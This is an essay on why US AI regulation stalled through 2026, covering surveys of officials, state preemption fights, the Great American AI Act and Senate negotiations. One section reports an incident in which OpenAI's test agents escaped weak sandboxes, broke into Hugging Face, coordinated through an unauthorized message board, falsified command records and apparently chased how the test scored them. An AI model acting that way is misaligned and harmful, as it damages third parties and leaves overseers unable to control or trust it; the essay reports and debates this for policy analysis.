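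The last step compares two forecasts, and nobody can check either one. But even someone who accepts that step has reason to want some rules, because China gains if its spies can steal an American model's weights. The Week's *AI* quotes an essay by Dean Ball, who had advised Trump, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden. They wanted both tighter controls on the chips China needs and mandatory audits of American developers' safety claims.

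A person's position on chip exports is a useful test of whether they sincerely fear a Chinese lead in AI, because anyone who fears that above all should want to keep the best chips out of China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants America to develop AI as fast as it can, but in 2025 he called the export controls on his company's chips a failure. He may sincerely think that the controls only encourage China to make its own chips, but Nvidia would also sell more chips without them.

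### Rules before and after the evidence

Lawmakers who regulate a risk early rely on a forecast that may be wrong, but if they wait, they may act too late to prevent harm. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But Congress did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

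Casper and colleagues quote several supporters of waiting for more evidence before regulating AI, a position shared by people who agree on little else. Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted new rules only once researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because no past data exists to calibrate them. A rule based on such an estimate could burden developers for years and still fail to address the danger that actually emerges.

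The most careful version comes from seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, in the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which allows rules that impose little burden and that a legislature can easily undo.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more will not correct the problem. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are also harder to measure than others. And a system can work well many times before it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did when it flew nine successful missions before exploding in 1986.

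Their main proposal separates two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them document their tests. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce that evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI.

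Some made-up figures show how this could appeal to a sceptic. Take a danger that, if real, would do $30 billion of damage a year, and that nobody will be able to prove for three years. A strict rule would prevent the damage and cost $1 billion a year. A reporting rule would cost $100 million and reveal the truth after one year. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real should reject the strict rule, which costs $3 billion over the three years and prevents

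1% × $90 billion = $900 million

of expected damage. But the same person should accept the reporting rule, which would let legislators act two years sooner and so prevent about

1% × $60 billion = $600 million.

The weak point is the assumption that reports would show how serious the risks are. They might do so for bias or fraud, which happen often. But if a catastrophe came without any smaller warning, the reports could look reassuring every year until it happened.

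Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations urging caution, which come from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, and a 1990 paper against action on the climate. Although the quotations sound alike, the US surgeon general had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody had comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe in 2024. Ozone is a better comparison, because the forecast of damage came before the evidence of it.

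The danger was also real in all of these examples. In the 1970s, by contrast, some biologists feared that moving genes between organisms would create new diseases. The US government imposed strict laboratory rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the diseases failed to appear. The episode counts against the forecasters but also shows that a government can loosen an early rule.

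Their most pointed charge concerns financial conflicts of interest. Five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta and several start-ups, and the article did not disclose them. It later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. Readers deserved to know, but the omission doesn't make the argument wrong. Bommasani also helped write the report behind California's SB 53. That law's main duties are on Casper and colleagues' list, so the two sides were closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggested.

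### What officials believe

Surveys of local officials help separate beliefs about AI from financial interest, since few local officials have a stake in an AI company. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Beliefs about risk and support for rules rose together, as the belief explanation predicts, but so much else happened between the surveys that they can't prove that one caused the other.

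Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered. The response rate was about 2%, so the sample probably favours people already interested in AI. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait.

| Survey and question | Democrats | Republicans |
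|---|---|---|
| Local officials, 2022: government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% |
| Local officials, 2023: government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |
| State legislators, 2021–22: AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| State legislators, 2021–22: prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |

The state legislators in the two parties were almost equally worried about the risks, but far apart on formal regulation. Hatz and colleagues found the same among local officials, whose party affected the policies they wanted more than the effects they expected from AI. So beliefs about government can probably explain most of the gap between the parties, which beliefs about AI can't. A Republican who thinks that agencies usually make things worse can fear AI and still oppose an AI agency, and no discovery about AI would change that view of agencies. Hawley similarly preferred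 lawsuits because he thought industries capture their regulators.

Legislators have sometimes passed a rule without agreeing on the danger. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on software that predicts whether a defendant can safely await trial at home. Supporters wanted proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents denied that bias was a problem. The sponsor dropped the requirement for proof but kept one to make the software's documentation public, and the bill passed unanimously. The documentation requirement was a form of process regulation, which Casper and colleagues recommended for frontier models years later.

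More recent surveys provide weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation, while Republicans preferred state regulation to federal by 40% to 28%, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Another 8% of Republicans, or about two people, wanted no regulation. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules, but does not give the number who answered. The best evidence about members of Congress themselves is what they did when the facts changed.

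### Mythos and Hugging Face as new evidence

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that gave AI companies largely free rein so that they could stay ahead of China, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos and limited it to selected firms because of its hacking ability. Three days later, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading financiers to discuss the threat to banks. Vice President JD Vance was "alarmed" on a call with the AI companies' chief executives, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gokmen's *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (2026). Trump issued his order on June 2.

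This looks like a change of belief, since Mythos had not altered what anyone in the White House stood to earn. But an account in The Verge, cited by The Week, also attributes the change to other countries starting to write their own rules and to David Sacks, the industry's main ally in the White House, losing his post as AI adviser in March. Voters were also turning against AI before an election. Mythos probably started the change, but these other pressures contributed to it.

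In the second event, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) took these figures from OpenAI's own report. Outside researchers led by METR found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test scored them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

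People drew opposite conclusions from these facts. Hawley saw "autonomous collusion and subversion of human oversight" and opened an investigation of OpenAI. Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the attack turned a danger policymakers had treated as a future concern into a present one. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He thought the agents had done exactly what people asked, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated systems in which developers run tests.

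LeCun is right that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But nobody had asked the agents to coordinate, and METR found that some had falsified the records of commands they ran, though on a small scale. His explanation also supports regulation more than he seems to think. If many laboratories do not understand basic cybersecurity, as he said, legislators could reasonably require them to meet a security standard whether or not AI threatens humanity.

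### Who changed position in 2026

Amodei moved furthest, from rejecting a pause to calling for a slowdown, partly because of the intrusion. Altman, whose company had caused it, agreed with him. Hawley and Blumenthal already wanted rules, so the evidence only strengthened their case. According to Solender, they wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. On the evening of the executives' posts, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, spoke to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a "path forward". Senator Kennedy planned to offer a measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

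Many legislators apparently responded less to the intrusion that OpenAI disclosed in July than to the people who built the models saying they were afraid. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after the disclosure, but its sponsors had already published a draft. The Senate became much more active in September, after AI researchers and then the chief executives had publicly raised the alarm. It is reasonable for non-experts to rely on such warnings, but doing so lets companies influence what legislators believe.

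Others kept their earlier views or returned to them. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", three months after signing an order on dangerous models. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against red tape, and Vance was again urging caution. Voters' views hardly changed, because most were already worried. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

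Huang is the best example for the view that commercial interest explains the disagreement. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also told CBS News that "we should go as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). Between August and mid-September, both the evidence of danger and the threat of a slowdown that would reduce chip sales had grown. His earlier and later positions are compatible, since he still opposed shipping unsafe products, but the change in emphasis suited Nvidia.

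Yann LeCun is a good example of someone whose position seems to come from his beliefs about risk rather than his employer's interests. He thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated when he worked for Meta, which gave its models away at the time. He has since left to found AMI Labs, which works on a different kind of AI, but his opinion hasn't changed. He still fears regulatory capture more than extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). His change of job is only a partial test of whether belief explains his position, because a start-up founder has his own reasons to dislike regulation.

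Some positions fit neither beliefs about risk nor financial interest. Masnick, who writes for the site Techdirt, noticed that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump forced Anthropic to withdraw two. The danger had not changed with the president, and a precedent for sudden shutdowns is bad for people who invest in AI. Party loyalty or dislike of Anthropic would explain their reaction better.

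Overall, people's beliefs about risk better predicted who would become alarmed, while their interests better predicted who would resist a slowdown. Neither predicted well which rule people would ask for. For example, Amodei and Altman responded to the same attack within three months, but one asked for a law and the other for an agreement among laboratories.

### Beliefs that suit the believer

The two explanations are hard to separate because a person's interests can shape their beliefs. In an experiment that Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of people negotiated over a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. The researchers assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random and paid participants according to the result. When people learned their role before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Those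 who already knew their role interpreted the same evidence in their own side's favour and sincerely expected the judge to agree with them.

An AI executive knows which conclusion would suit their company before reading the evidence. A chip seller may search a report of rogue AI agents for flaws and accept a reassuring report with little scrutiny, without ever lying. Outsiders can't tell this person from someone who reached the same view without being swayed by self-interest, or from someone who is lying.

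Beliefs about risk can also create business interests. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were more worried about safety, and they then built a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. People who share that worry apply to work there, while people who think the work is too dangerous to do at all stay away or resign. After a few years, the company's business interests closely match the beliefs it started with.

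Dates can sometimes separate a person's beliefs about risk from their financial interests. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and soon afterwards he called for governments to regulate it. OpenAI's profits cannot have caused that belief, because the company did not exist yet. By 2025, when he was running one of the world's most valuable start-ups, he had turned against the licences he had once supported, but in 2026 he was again warning that people could lose control of AI.

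## Why Congress has not turned partial agreement into law

A worried executive can make AI the main subject in Washington for a week, but passing a law requires enough legislators to vote for the same text. Representative Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits. Congress has not passed even these measures, partly because of its procedures.

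### The steps a bill must pass

1. A committee considers the bill. Its chair decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. Most bills get no further.
2. The whole chamber votes. In the House, the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority passes them. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule, and it takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate on most bills.
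3. The other chamber passes exactly the same text.
4. The president signs the bill or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

A bill dies if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of its two-year term, and its sponsors have to start again. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the Congress that ended in January 2025. They were still working on a successor in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

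### Three groups and three bills

A legislature can fail to agree on a law even when all its members want one. Suppose the Senate consists of three groups. The first wants to require developers to have a licence and would leave state laws alone. The second distrusts agencies and wants victims to be able to sue. The third wants a modest national disclosure rule that overrides state laws.

| Group | Senators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
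|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence group | 33 | Licences | Lawsuits | No law | National rule |
| Lawsuit group | 33 | Lawsuits | National rule | No law | Licences |
| National-rule group | 34 | National rule | Licences | No law | Lawsuits |

Each group would rather have no law than a rival group's bill. Supporters of licensing think the national rule would override stricter state laws, supporters of lawsuits fear a powerful agency, and supporters of the national rule fear unlimited damages.

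The Senate would prefer any of the three bills to no law by about two to one. But it would choose licences over lawsuits by 67 to 33, lawsuits over the national rule by 66 to 34, and the national rule over licences by 67 to 33. So whichever bill is on the floor, a majority would prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

The Senate could still stop at any point and pass the bill in front of it, but a few people control the steps, and together they can block every bill even though all 100 senators want a law. If the committee chair belongs to the lawsuit group, the licensing bill never gets a markup. If the majority leader belongs to the licence group, the national rule never reaches the floor. A president from the national-rule group can veto the lawsuit bill, which has 66 supporters, one short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

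Unlike these imaginary legislators, real ones can get around this problem by trading. A senator can accept a clause she dislikes in return for one she wants. Most of the serious work on AI in Congress since 2025 has been an attempt to make such a trade.

### Two tracks in 2023 and a report in 2024

The Senate did not reach the point of choosing between bills in 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley had a policy, but Schumer, who had none, controlled the Senate's schedule. The licensing body the two senators proposed would probably also have needed support from the Commerce Committee, which oversees the government's technical standards agency.

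Schumer's group finished its work in May 2024 with a report. It recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and on safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and it left committees to write any laws. Senators don't vote on a report clause by clause, so none had to accept or reject a licensing requirement or a right to sue. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said in November 2026 that there was a perception that "we haven't done anything" since the report.

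In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Hickok and Rotenberg blame Schumer's closed-door meetings, arguing that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Closed meetings probably did make it easier to avoid commitments, but Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings throughout 2023, and those did not lead to a law either.

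The budget took up much of Congress's time that autumn. Government funding was due to run out on September 30, about two weeks after the first forum, and Congress extended it for 45 days at the last moment. Three days later the House removed its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and it could not pass bills during the three weeks before it elected another. Congress did not finish the year's spending laws until March 2024. These events took some time and attention away from AI legislation, but they can't be the main reason it failed, because no broad AI bill was ready for a vote when the House stopped passing bills.

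### Why companies want one national rule

Blumenthal and Hawley could leave preemption out of their 2023 outline because no state yet had a law on frontier models. By 2026 preemption was the hardest question in almost every negotiation.

Congress can override state laws by setting a ceiling, which blocks stricter state rules, or a floor, which blocks only weaker ones. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Under a ceiling, developers would have 15 days everywhere. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but no state could allow more than 15 days.

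Companies want a ceiling because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so it depends on his own forecast of how much state laws would slow adoption.

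CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate that Keith covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Some online safety rules require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed for those checks. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the strictest rule.

Most differences between state laws on frontier models aren't conflicts of this kind. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. But the strictest state then sets the rule for the whole country, which is a drawback for companies. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, complained of a "creep of blue state laws" in WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. So a company may ask for a uniform rule partly because it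 expects that rule to be mild. Legislators could test this by offering a strict national rule and seeing which companies still wanted it.

### Why states and many members of both parties object

State legislators say they acted because Congress did not. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws. One signer, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who once worked at Google, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at the December debate.

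Preemption divides Republicans because they usually favour leaving regulation to the states. House Republican leaders have supported broad bans on state AI laws. But Daniel Cochrane, who works on technology at a conservative research group, told NPR that Texas, Florida and Utah had led the effort to hold technology companies accountable. Many Republicans who oppose preemption care most about children's safety, and fear that a federal AI law would protect children less than their own states' laws do.

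Most Democrats object for a different reason. They accept federal power but doubt that this Congress would use it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that overriding state laws would turn today's minimum standards into the maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He fears that Congress would pass a weak standard and then not return to the subject for decades.

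### The 99–1 vote and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans tried to override state laws without offering much in return. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, which states could give up to keep their AI laws.

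On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban had more support than that margin suggests. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and once the ban was certain to lose, even senators who had worked for it, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. But the vote did show that the ban could not win a majority, even when it didn't need 60 votes.

President Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress. In *Executive Order 14365* of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

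Pressure has done more than legal action to weaken or stop state AI rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Four months later, Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting Republican senator, so Republican voters in his district evidently didn't hold the bill against him.

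### The Great American AI Act as a bargain

The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, 2026 was the first serious attempt to trade federal AI rules for an override of state laws. Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state laws, according to Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan agreed after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos convinced her that the danger was urgent. Obernolte accepted federal requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and audits in return for a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

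The table shows why neither would give up their part separately.

| | Overrides state laws | Leaves stricter state laws standing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong federal standard | Companies get uniform rules, and safety advocates get more than the states can offer | Safety advocates gain, and companies have one more set of rules to follow |
| Weak federal standard | Companies gain, and safety advocates lose the only binding rules they have won | Little changes |

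Large developers already have to comply with California's law, so a federal law with the same requirements would bring them little except more paperwork unless it preempted the state laws. Safety advocates have reason to give up the state laws only if Congress offers something stronger.

In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), Trahan told Hendrix that she would override state laws only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard. The override would end in December 2029 if Congress passed the bill in 2026. She wanted the end date to force Congress to reconsider the law, which it had never had to do with Section 230.

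A federal standard could be very valuable to safety advocates. Bullock pointed out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks. He thought a "one-to-one" exchange, in which each federal rule replaced only the state rules on the same subject, would be very reasonable, but he objected that the draft's wording went further. It used the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law contains, so nobody could say which state laws a court would strike down.

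Timing was also a problem. State laws could lose their force as soon as the bill passed, while the federal standard depended on rules that the Commerce Department had yet to write, under a secretary who had shown little interest in AI safety. Safety advocates would have to give up state laws first and trust that federal rules would follow. Congress could address this by delaying the override until the federal rules took effect.

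The bargain had little support. Hendrix reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO attacked the override. Americans for Responsible Innovation bought advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Two software industry groups supported the draft.

The sponsors then proposed overriding fewer state laws. The FRONTIER Act of July would override state laws only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and would leave laws protecting children alone, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. This was close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had proposed. The bill also offered companies another benefit, which had some value after the sudden controls on Fable 5. Federal officials could restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic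 risk only through the bill's emergency orders, which would be subject to hearings and court review.

On November 19 Trahan announced a change to floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. This moves the bill from the left column of the table to the right. The change addresses most of the Democratic objections but removes the main thing that companies and Obernolte had asked for. Lau and colleagues report that he had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the two sponsors as writing in June that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

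A federal floor can also be hard to apply. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while the federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. Either law could be considered more protective. Unless Congress specifies who decides, developers will have to go to court to find out which one is.

### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

Meanwhile Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in the Senate. On September 10 Ashley Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce it the following week. It had powerful backers, since Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee.

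A Senate aide and a lobbyist described the plan in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable care to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. The same part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

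The bill again offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws, and the two sides disagreed about whether the exchange was fair. OpenAI backed the talks, while Anthropic and Democrats were sceptical. Anthropic's own draft bill also overrode state laws, so its doubts were presumably about the strength of the federal standard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak standard. She complained publicly within a day of the report that the bill was nearly ready, as Gold described in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

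The executives' call for a slowdown that weekend increased the pressure but did not resolve these issues. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that he already had great power over the companies. Reuters took his comments to mean that he wouldn't sign new rules. Speaker Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and warned that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Trump and Johnson each control a step in passing a bill. Thune told reporters that Congress could put up guardrails without losing that lead, but his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

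The House was about to leave for an election recess that would last until early November. According to Saxena, 107 Democrats joined in asking Johnson to delay it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes them as writing that reasonable minds might disagree about how to regulate AI, but that "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act." As with Schumer's show of hands, they could all support the request without choosing a bill.

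By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Trump and six companies signed their voluntary Accord the same day. Cantwell published her own framework on October 7, with a larger role for federal testing.

Democrats had a good reason to wait, because they expected to win at least one chamber. A senator who thinks a compromise is worth 40% as much as the bill she wants should normally wait only if her own bill has a better than 40% chance of passing later. But if the president will probably veto the compromise too, she loses little by refusing it. Trump's opposition made a law unlikely, which made Democrats less willing to give anything up for one.

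### One draft and eleven bills

The committee system was also an obstacle for Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. The 269-page draft covered research, school lessons and worker training as well as safety, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split most of it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject, and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act.

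Splitting a bill gets it through committees faster, but it also undoes some of the bargain. A member who doesn't care about catastrophic risk might have accepted the safety rules to get money for research, but can now vote for the research alone. Even the FRONTIER Act went to more than one committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told an industry conference in September. He hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

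### The next Congress

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. From January, Democrats can decide which bills get hearings and votes, but they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate.

The veto is a bigger obstacle than the 60-vote rule, which Democrats could abolish with a simple majority. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. For the next two years, a law on frontier models needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override him.

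A revolt is not impossible, and Trump has changed his mind before, as his June order showed. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats fit their proposals to the March 2026 framework in which the White House asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity prices down. He acknowledged that it would be hard for them to do this and also satisfy their voters.

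Democrats haven't agreed on who should write the bill either. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together. Some incoming House committee chairs lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdiction, and Cruz said that taking the subject away from the existing Senate committees "makes no sense". A single committee would remove the problem that broke up the June draft, but it would take power from the chairs whose cooperation any bill needs.

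Congress has made more progress on narrower subjects. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on data centres, electricity costs and permits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither bill required lawmakers to decide how dangerous frontier models are or whether states may regulate them.

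### Why California, New York, Illinois and Europe succeeded

One-party control helps pass an AI law if the party wants it, but it isn't enough. It may partly explain why California, New York and Illinois passed laws, since Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office in each state and did not need Republican votes. But Democrats also run Massachusetts, where the AI provisions were still in a conference committee in November, and a Democratic governor vetoed California's SB 1047. Republicans controlled the whole Utah government when Fiefia's bill died, and they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2025 and 2026. The European Union passed its law without one-party control, as no party has ever had a majority in the European Parliament.

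Having fewer points at which someone can block a bill is at most a partial explanation for why these legislatures acted when Congress did not. A bill in California has to pass committees, two chambers and a governor, much as a federal bill has to pass committees, two chambers and a president. The main difference is the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule. SB 53 would have survived such a rule, since it won 74% of all seats in the California Assembly and 73% in the state Senate. These margins partly reflect large Democratic majorities, but few members voted against the bill.

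Passing laws isn't easy in the EU either. The Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population between them, more than the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking also requires at least four countries. They were therefore one government short of being able to stop the AI Act, whereas a US president can veto a bill alone. In February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed the deal.

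Modest demands seem to have helped bills pass more than a narrow subject did, though narrowness is the last common explanation for their success. That explanation fits the states, where CSIS found that modest bills passed and demanding ones failed. It doesn't fit the EU's AI Act, which covers everything from toys to border control. Europe could pass a broad law partly because it began early and spent more than three years on it. The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the June draft, but it would still let the commerce secretary stop a model, and it hasn't passed either.

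Preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws, is probably the largest difference between Congress's situation and that of California and the EU, which have both passed AI laws. California could pass SB 53 without overriding anyone else's law. The EU's AI Act generally stops member countries from adding their own restrictions on the matters it covers, but those countries had hardly any AI laws when the Commission proposed the act in 2021. Congress likewise had few state AI laws to override in 2023. Now each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal law that overrides it, and gives that state's members of Congress a reason to vote against one.
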